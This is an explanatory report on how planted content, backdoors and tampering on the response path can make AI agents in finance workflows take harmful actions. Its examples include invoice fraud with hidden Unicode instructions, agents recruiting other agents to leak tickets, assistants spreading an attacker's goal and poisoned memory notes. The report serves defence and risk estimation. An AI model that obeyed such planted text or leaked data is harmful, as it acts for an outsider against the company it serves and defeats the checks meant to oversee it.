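# Manipulated AI outputs and the agents that act on them in business workflows

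## How a model's output becomes an action in a business workflow

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies first used these models mainly to write things for people to read, such as summaries and draft replies. Many now also connect them to payment systems, customer databases and mailboxes, so the model's output can start a bank transfer or change a record without anyone retyping it. Anyone who can influence that output can then influence the transfer or the record. Security researchers have worked on this problem since 2022 and have found ways to reduce it, but none that removes it.

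### Text for people, tool calls for software

A model output is whatever the model returns. It may be prose for a person, a score or label (an invoice's fraud risk, say), or a tool call, which is a structured piece of text that names an operation and the values to use with it. A tool call for a payment might look like this:

`schedule_payment(supplier="Harlow Packaging", amount=18400.00, account="...4471")`

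Ordinary software, not the model, makes the payment. It reads the line, looks up the function with that name and runs it with those three values. When a model writes prose instead, a person has to read it and act on it before it has any effect, and a clerk who reads "pay Harlow $184,000" may remember that the order was for a tenth of that. A tool call runs without this human check unless somebody builds one in.

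An agent is software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the model's tool calls and feeds the results back to it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts this with a bare model, which takes one input and produces one output, so input and output filters can cover it. An agent also keeps state between steps, plans ahead and calls tools such as payment interfaces, and each of these capabilities gives an attacker a new way to interfere.

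### One pass through the agent loop

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop. At round $k$, the model receives a context $c_{k-1}$, which holds the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The model returns an action $a_k$, which is either "stop" or a call to some tool $t$ with arguments $x$. If the action is a call, the agent runs the tool, gets a result $y_k$ and appends the whole exchange to the context, which becomes $c_k$ for the next round.

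A hypothetical manufacturer uses an agent to handle accounts payable. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers email, extracts the supplier, amount and bank account from each, and compares them with the purchase order and the supplier's record on file. If everything matches, it schedules payment. One morning a clerk asks it to pay the new invoices, using the bank accounts on file.

In the first round, the context contains little beyond the clerk's request, and the model returns a tool call that opens the newest email. The agent runs the call and appends the email and the text of the attached PDF, which lists Harlow Packaging, $18,400 and an account number. In the second round, the model returns calls for the purchase order and Harlow's record, and the agent fetches and appends both. In the third round, with all of this in context, the model returns the `schedule_payment` line above. The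 agent passes it to the payment system, which books the transfer and sends back a confirmation number. In the fourth round, the model returns "stop" and a two-line summary for the clerk.

Only the third round contains a consequential action, meaning one that moves money, changes a record, grants access or sends something outside the organisation. The values in that call came from text that entered the context earlier and stayed there, some of it written by an outsider. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for testing agents against planted instructions. In undefended runs of four rounds, instructions that first appeared in round one succeeded 61% of the time, against 15% for round two, 6% for round three and zero for round four. Part of this decline occurs because an instruction that arrives with the last result has few or no calls left to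 corrupt. In runs of three rounds, the success rate fell only from 40% for round one to 35% for round two. Still, an invoice agent opens the outsider's document first, and instructions in that position succeeded most often in these data.

### Manipulation, error and plain lying

If the account number in the third round is not Harlow's, the model may have garbled it, or an attacker may have caused the change. A manipulated output is one that an attacker has caused to differ from what the task and the organisation's records warrant. If no attacker caused the difference, it is an ordinary model error.

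The cause of a bad output hardly matters for limiting the damage. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction" and lists both invented content and prompt injection as triggers. The cause does matter a great deal for estimating how often things go wrong. An account number that the model garbles will often fail the bank's format check or belong to nobody, whereas an attacker supplies a valid number for an account they can empty, and can send wording that worked once to many other companies.

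The other half of the definition, what the task and records warrant, needs more care because an agent has to rely on outsiders for some information. A supplier, for example, is the right source for its own invoice number. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, distinguishes attacks from ordinary misinformation by authority, meaning a source's right to settle a given decision. In one test case, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record shows $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99. If the agent refunds the larger amount, this counts as an attack, because the buyer has determined a figure that the user said should come from the record. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false story about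 damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

The same test applies to the invoice example. If Harlow bills for 400 cartons but ships 380, and the manufacturer keeps no record of deliveries, the records support paying in full. Harlow has cheated its customer, but nobody has manipulated the output, and no security measure on the agent would catch the overcharge. If a delivery record does show 380 cartons and text in the invoice leads the agent to disregard it, the output is manipulated.

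This line is hard to draw. Two annotators independently checked the 111 cases that Zhang and colleagues had designed to be clear. They agreed 98% of the time on whether accepting the planted text would produce the harmful outcome, but only 85% of the time on whether the task had fixed the right answer or named the source that decides it. A real finance department may never have written down whether a new account number in an email has any authority, and until it does, nobody can say whether an output that uses the new number is wrong.

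### Where the attacker can get in

The attacker can change the content that the model reads, the model itself, or the answer on its way back.

Attacks through content are the best studied. The attacker uses planted content, meaning text or data placed where a model will read it during ordinary work. Researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to approve it for interview. A fraudster could put a new account number in an invoice in white text on a white background.

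Planted content can be phrased as a statement instead of a command. Of the attack texts that Zhang and colleagues wrote for the refund case, one is an order to pay the higher sum, while another is only a statement that the displayed $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance. They call an attack "task tampering" when it corrupts a value or decision in the current task without changing the task itself. An accounts-payable agent under such an attack still processes Harlow's invoice in the right order and with the right tools, but it pays the wrong account.

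Changing the model takes more access. An attacker might slip bad examples into its training data or alter its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. This can create a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a particular trigger appears. Chu reviews a benchmark that covers eight ways of building backdoors. In the invoice example, the trigger could be an innocuous phrase in the payment reference, so an inspector who read the invoice closely would find nothing wrong.

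The last point of attack is the response path, the route an output takes from the model provider to the agent. Many companies send this traffic through a relay, an intermediary that forwards requests and responses and can read both. Somebody who controls a point on that path can change the account number in a tool call after the model has produced it correctly. Neither screening the invoice nor using a better model would prevent this.

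Investigators can often tell these cases apart from logs, if both the company and the provider keep them. If the provider's copy of the output has the right account and the agent's copy has the wrong one, the change happened on the response path. If the provider's copy already has the wrong account and that number appears in the retrieved documents, planted content is the likely cause. A wrong number that appears in no document suggests a backdoor in the model or an ordinary model error, which can be very hard to tell apart after a single incident.

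### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted an experiment with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to ignore the directions and return a taunt. The model returned the taunt. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's username into a database command without checking it, so a visitor can delete a table by including a command in the username.

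Databases prevent injection by letting the program send the command and the username separately, so that the database never executes the username. Willison hoped for a model that would likewise take instructions and data as separate inputs. One GPT-3 variant already did, but injections placed in its data input still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

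The model receives the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the text of Harlow's PDF as one sequence of tokens, and it computes a likely next token from the whole sequence. As *ASIDE* (2025) points out, an ordinary model converts instructions and data into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same way, so the word "pay" starts out as the same vector whether it came from the clerk or the invoice. *ASIDE* proposes rotating the vectors for data, which improved the measured separation between instructions and data. Developers label parts of the context as coming from a user or a tool, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) judges that such labels are not a hard security boundary.

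*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a passage's style can determine whose text a model treats it as, almost regardless of its label. The study trained simple classifiers to detect this from a model's internal activations, using identical web text under different labels so that only the labels could make a difference. It then ran them on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as its reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every word was labelled as user text. That was one conversation on one small open model, but the measure also tracked real failures. Success over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

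Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot. Part of it concerns how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guesser still errs at a rate of

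$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie: 0 if their representations have the same distribution, 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. At the model's first layer the overlap is certain, because both kinds of text share words. Deeper in the network, where each word's representation has absorbed its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, which is the softest point in the argument. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee. A model that resisted 999 attacks in 1,000 would be perfectly consistent with it.

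The proof does not apply where something outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. This exception matters for payments because such an action gate can use ordinary code to compare the account number with the supplier's record, and no wording in the invoice changes how that comparison runs.

### From a chatbot trick to a business risk

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect attacks, in which the malicious instructions are in text the model reads. In 2022 most people had pictured the chatbot's user as the attacker. The paper showed that Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in a user's browser, would follow instructions on that page that the user could not see. Developers were already training models to output calls to other software, and the paper warned that planted text could control whether and how an application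 made those calls.

OWASP's lists show the same shift toward actions. Its 2023 list for machine learning includes the output integrity attack, in which, according to Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks*, an attacker gains access to a model's output and falsifies it, for example by intercepting it in transit. The 2025 list for language models has two entries on what happens after the model answers. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers software that passes on an output without checking it properly, as when the accounts-payable agent sends any account number straight to the bank. Excessive agency covers agents with more functions, permissions or independence than their job needs. An invoice agent that can create new payees, when its job is to pay existing ones, has excessive agency even if no one attacks it.

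OWASP (2026) tested the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents for its 2026 edition, and excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling fell to last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection stayed first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded cases remain relatively few, so its rank is based more on expert judgement than on the incident count. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 list has a separate entry for answers that somebody alters in transit, so a team that uses only the language-model list could easily leave the response path unguarded.

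## Working out how much harm a manipulated output could do

An agent that gets a false account number in a tool call sends the money, where a clerk might have stopped to check. The agent can also repeat the mistake, pass it to other agents or store it where later runs will rely on it. A company can estimate the cost of each of these outcomes in advance, mostly from figures its finance department already has.

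### From a wrong value to a loss

People take time to read an output, and fraud often fails in that time. One of the 465 respondents to AFP (2026), the Association for Financial Professionals' annual survey of corporate treasury staff, described an example. A fraudster posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts-payable staff confirmed them by calling the number in that same email. The company's system then failed to store the new details, so the payment went to the right account. When the fraudster complained, the company paid again by wire, but the money came back because the fraudulent account could not accept wires. Someone then spoke to the real client. The staff had done the check badly, and two accidents gave them enough time to do it properly. An agent might treat the returned wire as a failed step and try another payment method.

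The attacker also gains the agent's permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the name. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates code, that could write debugging notes to any file the user named. Engineers later gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but that directory also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging notes, the operating system allowed it because of the permission Tymshare had granted the compiler for statistics, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

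Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added a permission. An invoice agent can go wrong in the same way. As long as it can pay only accounts already on file, text planted in an invoice is unlikely to send money to a stranger. If the company then lets the agent edit supplier records, the same text can make it add the stranger's account, which it can then pay. Nobody has changed the model or its instructions, and the person who approved the new tool may never have thought about invoices.

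Hardy's remedy was to have the user hand over the right to write to one particular file along with its name. David C doubts that a language model can have an equivalent, calls such models "inherently confusable", and advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. This assumption is pessimistic, since a fraudster who plants text in an invoice still has to get the model to carry out each step. But it is easy to apply by asking what a thief could do in an hour with the agent's login.

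Speed matters most where the agent performs the same action many times. Suppose a refund agent handles 40 cases an hour and a false policy note leads it to overpay each refund by $20. It loses $800 an hour, or $9,600 over a twelve-hour night. A clerk misled by the same note would also overpay by $20 per refund but would process fewer refunds, and a colleague might notice. The accounts-payable agent pays each supplier once a week, so speed adds little to its losses.

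### Agents that pass work to each other

Many business platforms let one agent hand part of a task to another. The second agent then receives text that an outsider may have influenced, but the text arrives as a request from a fellow agent. ServiceNow sells software for managing companies' internal requests, such as IT tickets, and its Now Assist agents can hand off tasks this way. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such systems, showed how an ordinary user could exploit this feature.

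Costello gave an administrator access to two of ServiceNow's stock agents, one that read and categorized tickets and another that could read, create and update records. Costello then set up a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket in that user's name. The ticket's description contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one before doing anything else, and to look for other agents if it could not do so itself. When the administrator set the categorizing agent to work on the ticket, the platform brought in the record agent to make the change. The restricted text ended up in the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it.

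The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to grant a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company. Three default settings let agents recruit each other: the underlying model supported it, agents in the same channel automatically joined one team, and any published agent was visible to its teammates. ServiceNow told Costello that all this was intended and updated its documentation. Costello also described it to The Hacker News (2025) as "expected behavior."

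This was a demonstration on a test system, so it gives no success rate, and it worked only because the tools could run without a person approving each step. It does show that rating agents one at a time is a mistake. The categorizing agent could in effect do whatever the most powerful agent on its team could do, even though it looks harmless on its own because it reads and sorts tickets.

Manipulation can also spread between agents that cannot message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this in 36 simulated workflows, half in workplaces such as customer support and half in private life. Each workflow had between 3 and 12 people, and each person had an assistant with its own private memory. The assistants read and wrote files only when their users asked, and the users passed the files around. The researchers gave one assistant a document containing planted instructions to remember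 a certain goal and to send every file it later wrote through an outside web service. The attacker ran this service, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions into each file.

| Model behind every assistant | Assistants that took on the attacker's goal | Runs in which it survived at least four hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
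| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

Once an assistant opened a file carrying the text, it took on the goal in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and in every case with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The spread was slower than this because most files an assistant opened did not carry the text. With Luna, each hand-off led to another about 71% of the time, so half of the surviving chains died out every two steps. With DeepSeek, the figure was 98%, and most chains were still going when the simulation ended. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted documents, even Luna's assistants took on the goal in 60 to 80% of cases.

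An attacker would have needed a good deal of preparation to get these numbers. The researchers tuned the text separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The attack also relied on the assistants being able to contact an outside service, so a company that restricts outgoing connections would block this version of it. The researchers counted assistants that stored the goal, which ranged from a preference for Coca-Cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software, but they did not measure money lost. At least 96% of the affected assistants sent files to the attacker's service, which would be a serious leak in itself for a finance department.

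*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found much less spread in a simpler setting. It tested prompts designed to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret, and they mostly failed. In one case an agent revealed it, but the other two did not repeat it. This is weak evidence of resistance, because nobody had tuned the prompts to spread. In another test, with one agent coordinating several others, a prompt failed in all five trials when sent once and succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times.

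In accounts payable, a manipulated output is most likely to reach the buyer's agent in an invoice written by a supplier's agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the buyer then cannot see or control how a compromise at the supplier reaches it. The buyer can still limit what its own agent does with the invoice.

### Errors that stay behind

A payment to the wrong account is a single loss, but a wrong account number in the supplier's record causes another loss with each invoice. The usual check does not catch the error because the agent compares each payment with the false number on file, finds that they match and pays.

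This happens without agents too. A respondent to the AFP survey described a fraudster who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company "processed in the normal way with all approval steps". The fraudster also asked for a change of bank account, and somebody entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it.

Errors can also persist in the notes that many agents keep from one task to the next. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored note that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval. An attacker replaces it with a note that a particular customer's account is "pre-authorized". Nothing happens until that customer next asks for a large refund, perhaps weeks later and in a conversation that contains no planted text.

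Zou and colleagues also measured how much such edits cost. They ran each task with clean memory and with edited memory, and scored the loss as the share of the task's requirements that the agent failed to meet:

$$\text{added loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{clean}}\right]$$

They then chose edits from a fixed set in two ways. Choosing the edits most likely to succeed raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points over a random choice, but raised the added loss by only 0.013. Choosing the edits that did most damage raised it by 0.100, or ten percentage points more unmet requirements. So a security test that reports only how often attacks succeed can miss most of the difference between a nuisance and a disaster. (The attacker in this study could rehearse on copies of the agent, which a real one may not be able to do.)

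Delay also makes the damage hard to measure. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for attacks planted in one session and carried out in another. A company that wants a figure for its own agent will have to plant a false note or record in a test system and count the later actions that rely on it.

### Estimating the loss

A rough estimate for a year needs five numbers:

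$$\text{expected loss} = N \times p \times m \times L \times k$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs an attacker has interfered with, $p$ is the chance that the action is tampered with, and $m$ is the chance that no later check stops it. $L$ is the loss per action, and $k$ is the number of actions affected before somebody discovers the problem.

For example, a haulage firm bills the manufacturer $8,000 every week. If an attacker diverts one payment, $k$ is 1 and the loss is $8,000. If the attacker changes the bank account in the firm's record and the manufacturer finds out after five invoices, $k$ is 5 and the loss is $40,000. The planted text may be almost identical in both cases, but the loss depends on whether the agent can edit the record and how quickly anyone notices.

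Suppose that 100 attacked invoices arrive each year, 5% of them change the agent's action, and later checks miss one in five of those. These invented rates give $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1$ successful attack a year, so the expected yearly loss is $8,000 for diverted payments or $40,000 for changed records. Halving the time to discovery would save about as much as halving the model's error rate, and is probably easier.

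People are more likely to get $m$ wrong than any other number here. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 claims that a particular safeguard works against a particular attack. The sources had directly tested only 278 of them, and strong protection was uncommon. Until a company has tested a check against the relevant attack, it should set $m$ to 1 for that check. It should also estimate $m$ separately for each action, because checking against the supplier's record may stop a diverted payment but will do nothing about a changed record.

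It is safer to set $L$ to the full amount lost, without subtracting money the company might recover. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 fraud cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze 58% of it, according to Security Point Break (2026). Among the organisations in the AFP survey that suffered payment fraud, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of the money and 20% recovered nothing. The FBI's average probably overstates the chance of recovery when a record has been changed, since by the fifth weekly payment the first was sent a month earlier.

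The average annual loss also doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. If 100 invoices are attacked in a year and each attack has a 1% chance of success, one is expected to succeed. If the attempts are independent, there is a 37% chance of no loss, and more than four losses would be very rare. But an attacker may send the same wording 100 times to the same model, so the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 99 years in 100 pass without a loss and the hundredth brings 100 diverted payments, or $800,000. The expected loss is $8,000 a year in both cases, but a company that could survive a few separate losses might not survive losing $800,000 in one year. It therefore needs to estimate the largest possible loss as well as the average.

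### People make the same mistakes

Finance departments lost large sums to this kind of fraud long before they had agents. In 2025, the FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals use email to pose as a supplier or executive. The losses came to $3.046 billion, according to the law firm Adams and Reese, or about $123,000 per complaint. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) ranked only investment fraud as more costly. AFP estimates that about 20% of attempts succeed, although 96% of the organisations it surveyed have a policy for verifying changes to invoices and bank details.

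Given the staff's record, there is a good argument for using an agent. It can look up the purchase order for every invoice without tiring, and embarrassment won't stop it from questioning a request from the chief executive. If staff let through 20% of attempts and an agent with its checks lets through 4%, the agent cuts losses on single payments by four-fifths.

The agent's advantage shrinks if its mistakes last longer. An agent that lets through 4% of attempts but repeats each error for five payments loses as much as staff who let through 20% but catch each error after one payment. Staff sometimes take longer, as the hijacked-mailbox case shows, so a company should compare how quickly it discovers errors by its agent and its staff before assuming that staff would lose less.

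The consistency also comes mostly from ordinary software, such as a program that compares account numbers, so agents get some of the credit for careful checking that the software does. A company can run the same software just as easily on payments that people prepare.

AFP found that 17% of organisations use AI against payment fraud, and those that do report better detection. This is a good reason to have AI check payments, but a much weaker reason to let it make them, because software can flag a suspicious invoice for a person without having the power to pay it.

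None of these surveys tested staff and agents on the same fraud attempts, so it is still unclear which handles them better. People's poor record is a reason to consider an agent, but it does not help a company decide which actions the agent should be allowed to take.

### A table of actions and authority

To make that decision, the company can draw up a table with a row for each value the agent can set. The company first lists every tool the agent can call, including the tools of any other agent it can recruit, and every value each tool accepts. Then somebody from finance names the source with authority over each value. They have to do this before an incident, because people can disagree about which source has authority even in cases that look clear.

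The next column records where the agent gets the value. An engineer should confirm this from logs, since the agent's instructions may describe a different source. The last two columns cover whether anyone can reverse the action and the largest possible loss. The loss figure should be based on limits that the payment system enforces. An instruction to the agent not to pay more than $50,000 doesn't count as a limit, because planted text can override it.

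In the table below, the manufacturer's payment system blocks any transfer above $50,000, each supplier bills once a week, and a wrong account goes unnoticed for five payments.

| Value the agent sets | Who has authority over it | Where the agent gets it | Can the company reverse the action? | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Supplier | Invoice | Yes, by correcting the entry | $50,000, if a new number gets a paid invoice through a second time |
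| Amount | Purchase order and delivery record | Invoice, compared with the order | Usually, through a credit from a genuine supplier | $50,000 |
| Bank account for one payment | Finance, after confirming with the supplier | Supplier record, or the invoice if the agent is manipulated | Only if a bank freezes the money in time | $50,000 |
| Bank account in the supplier record | Finance, after confirming with the supplier | Email or invoice | The record, yes; the payments, rarely | $250,000 per supplier |
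| Payment date | Contract | Invoice | Until the bank sends the money | Late fees or lost interest |
| Recipient of the payment notice | Supplier record | Supplier record, or the email being answered | No | Disclosure of payment details |

The rows to worry about are those where the agent takes a value from someone who has no authority to set it. For example, the agent reads the bank account from an invoice, even though an invoice should not determine which account is paid.

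Some combinations of rows are worse than any single row. Chu observes that harm often comes from several actions that are each permitted, such as editing a supplier's record and then paying from it here. An agent that can only make payments is limited to $50,000 per diverted payment, but one that can also edit records could lose $250,000 on every supplier whose record it changes. If a batch of planted invoices covers ten suppliers, the loss could reach $2.5 million.

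The manufacturer can remove most of that exposure by taking away the tool that edits supplier records, though clerks would then have to type in a few changes a month. The clerks can still make the mistake themselves, and a false record they enter will mislead the agent just as much. The remaining rows need limits that software enforces outside the model, and the manufacturer can set these limits in the order of the last column.

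## Finding where outsiders can plant content that the model reads

An attacker who cannot tamper with the model or the response path has to plant text where the model will read it, and a company can list the places where an attacker could do this. Email and attachments are obvious. People more often forget the description line on a bank transfer, the documentation that comes with a tool, and the notes an agent saves for itself. Attackers have already tried several of these routes against real companies, although documented losses are rare.

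### Tracing text back to its author

The best place to start is the agent's logs. An engineer can take a week of ordinary runs, split everything the model received into passages, and note which tool returned each one. The engineer then asks who could have written each passage, which is often someone other than the person or system that delivered it.

When the manufacturer's agent pays Harlow, it reads an email, a PDF, a purchase order, a supplier record and a confirmation from the payment system. The first four could contain an outsider's words. The email and PDF arrive from outside. The purchase order and supplier record are internal, but a buyer may have copied the order's item descriptions from Harlow's quote, and a clerk may have pasted an old email into the notes on the supplier record.

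Logs miss the routes that an agent seldom uses, such as a web search that it runs only when a supplier isn't on file. The engineer therefore also has to go through the list of tools and mark each one that can return text from an outsider. For an accounts-payable agent, the result might look like this:

| Where the text enters | Who can write it | What staff may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Headers, the plain-text copy, hidden parts of the HTML |
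| Attachment | Whoever made the file, who may not be the sender | White or tiny text, document properties |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can invite an employee | The description, if nobody opens the invitation |
| Web page | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Code comments, data for search engines, image descriptions |
| Payment description | Anyone who sends the company money | Little, though few people read it |
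| Support ticket | Any customer, supplier or employee who can file one | Long descriptions and attached logs |
| Retrieved document | Its author and everyone who can edit it | Comments, and text copied from elsewhere |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | Usually all of it |
| Message from another agent | Anyone whose text that agent has read | Usually all of it |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent was reading when it saved the note | The note, unless someone opens the memory |

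Email needs several entries because one message can contain several texts. It often includes both an HTML version, which the mail program displays, and a plain-text version. In TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint describes recent attacks in which the two were completely different. An agent that used the plain-text version would read a message that the clerk never saw.

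Retrieved documents are passages that the agent's software finds by searching the company's files and adds to the context. An attacker can plant one without sending it to the agent, by getting it into a folder that the software searches and waiting for a search to match it.

The model receives tool descriptions before the agent opens its first invoice, but they are easy to overlook because they seem to be part of the software. If the manufacturer uses an outside vendor's currency converter, the vendor could add a sentence about how to handle payments to the tool's description. The vendor could also do this in an update, months after somebody at the manufacturer approved the tool.

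### Why the model receives text that people cannot see

An email contains text and instructions for displaying it. A mail program follows those instructions to show the message on the screen, but an agent usually passes the text to the model without rendering it. If the instructions make a sentence white on a white background, shrink it to nothing or place it beyond the edge of the page, a person can't see the sentence, but the model still receives it.

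Some characters are invisible without any such styling. Computers store each character as a number under a standard called Unicode. Microsoft (2026) describes a little-used block of Unicode that contains a second copy of the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Each copy has the number of the original plus a fixed amount, written here in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use:

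$$\text{number of the invisible copy} = \text{number of the original} + \text{E0000}$$

The letter "A" has the number 41 in this notation, so its invisible copy is E0041. Most fonts draw nothing for these copies, but a model can decode them as text. The copies have a legitimate use in emoji such as the Welsh flag, which is a plain flag followed by invisible letters spelling "gbwls" and an end marker. Phones draw the whole sequence as one picture.

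Microsoft searched customers' email for these invisible characters, hoping to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. But the messages Microsoft sampled from this surge contained no instructions to a model. Spammers had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters looking for those words would miss them. A count of emails with invisible characters is therefore a poor measure of how often people attack agents.

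### The invoice campaign of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, observed an invoice fraud that also targeted AI agents. It published its findings on 26 October in *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, a post listed on its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign in detail.

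The visible part of the emails was ordinary fraud. They went mostly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the same company. Each included a fake invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company. A made-up chain of earlier replies made it look as if others had already discussed the bill, and the emails offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

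The attacker had also hidden a short instruction in each email, written in invisible Unicode characters inside an HTML element with white text, a one-pixel font and no height or width. Any agent that followed the instruction would forward the email, with the PDF unchanged, to an accounts-payable address.

The forwarded invoice would reach accounts payable from the financial controller's own mailbox, so it would look much more like an approved bill than the same PDF from a stranger. Forwarding an email isn't a consequential action under the usual definition, since it moves no money and the message stays inside the company. A rule that holds only payments and mail leaving the company for approval would therefore let it through.

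The attacker seems to have researched each target but may have guessed the address. The attacker put a variation of the controller's username after a plus sign in the first half of the address, where many mail systems ignore it. In Sublime's redacted version, the part before the plus sign was a generic accounts-payable name on the target's own domain. The forwarded email would presumably have reached nobody unless the company had a mailbox with that name.

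Sublime tried the hidden text on several models. Some never mentioned it, some included it in their summary of the email, and others flagged it as an attack and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not name the models or give counts, and describes no test in which an agent forwarded the email. The results show that the models' responses differed, but not how many models would have followed the instruction. A response that doesn't mention the hidden text is also hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the instruction or never received the characters.

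Trent mentions no company that lost money. If one did pay, it would be hard to tell whether the hidden text contributed, because the visible email was a complete fraud attempt on its own. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails from other attackers that were also designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

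### Planted content without an instruction

A hidden command's purpose is usually obvious once somebody finds it, but a false statement in plain view is much harder to recognize. Microsoft (2026) describes a fraud campaign of more than a million emails that resembles the October one but has no hidden text. The sender posed as the target company's chief executive and asked accounts payable for a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. Below the request was a forged exchange between the chief executive and ServiceNow, along with a fake invoice.

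An agent that read this email would find a bill, a supplier and what looked like the chief executive's approval. Every genuine invoice asks for payment, so the request isn't suspicious on its own. The email is an attack because it falsely claims that the chief executive has approved the payment, and nothing in the wording shows that the claim is false.

Forcepoint, another security company, tested whether forged threads also mislead models. In an earlier test, in August 2026, its researcher Ben Gibney put hidden instructions into emails and ran them through an unprotected summarizer. The title of his report, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, indicates that the attack worked every time. The follow-up in September used six emails, with the planted text in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or hidden. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden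 Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that forged content in the thread could change the summary even with no hidden text and nothing that read like a command. Both were laboratory tests, and neither involved an agent that could make payments.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack on the assistant of bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sent a customer €0.02 with planted text in the description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description too. It then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

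The text contained an instruction that resembled ordinary transaction data, and Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection did not stop it. This was a controlled demonstration, and the bank has since fixed the flaw. A manufacturer has the same kind of entry point if it uses an agent to match incoming payments with its invoices. It prints its account number on those invoices so that customers can pay, so anyone who has seen one can get text to the agent by sending a small transfer.

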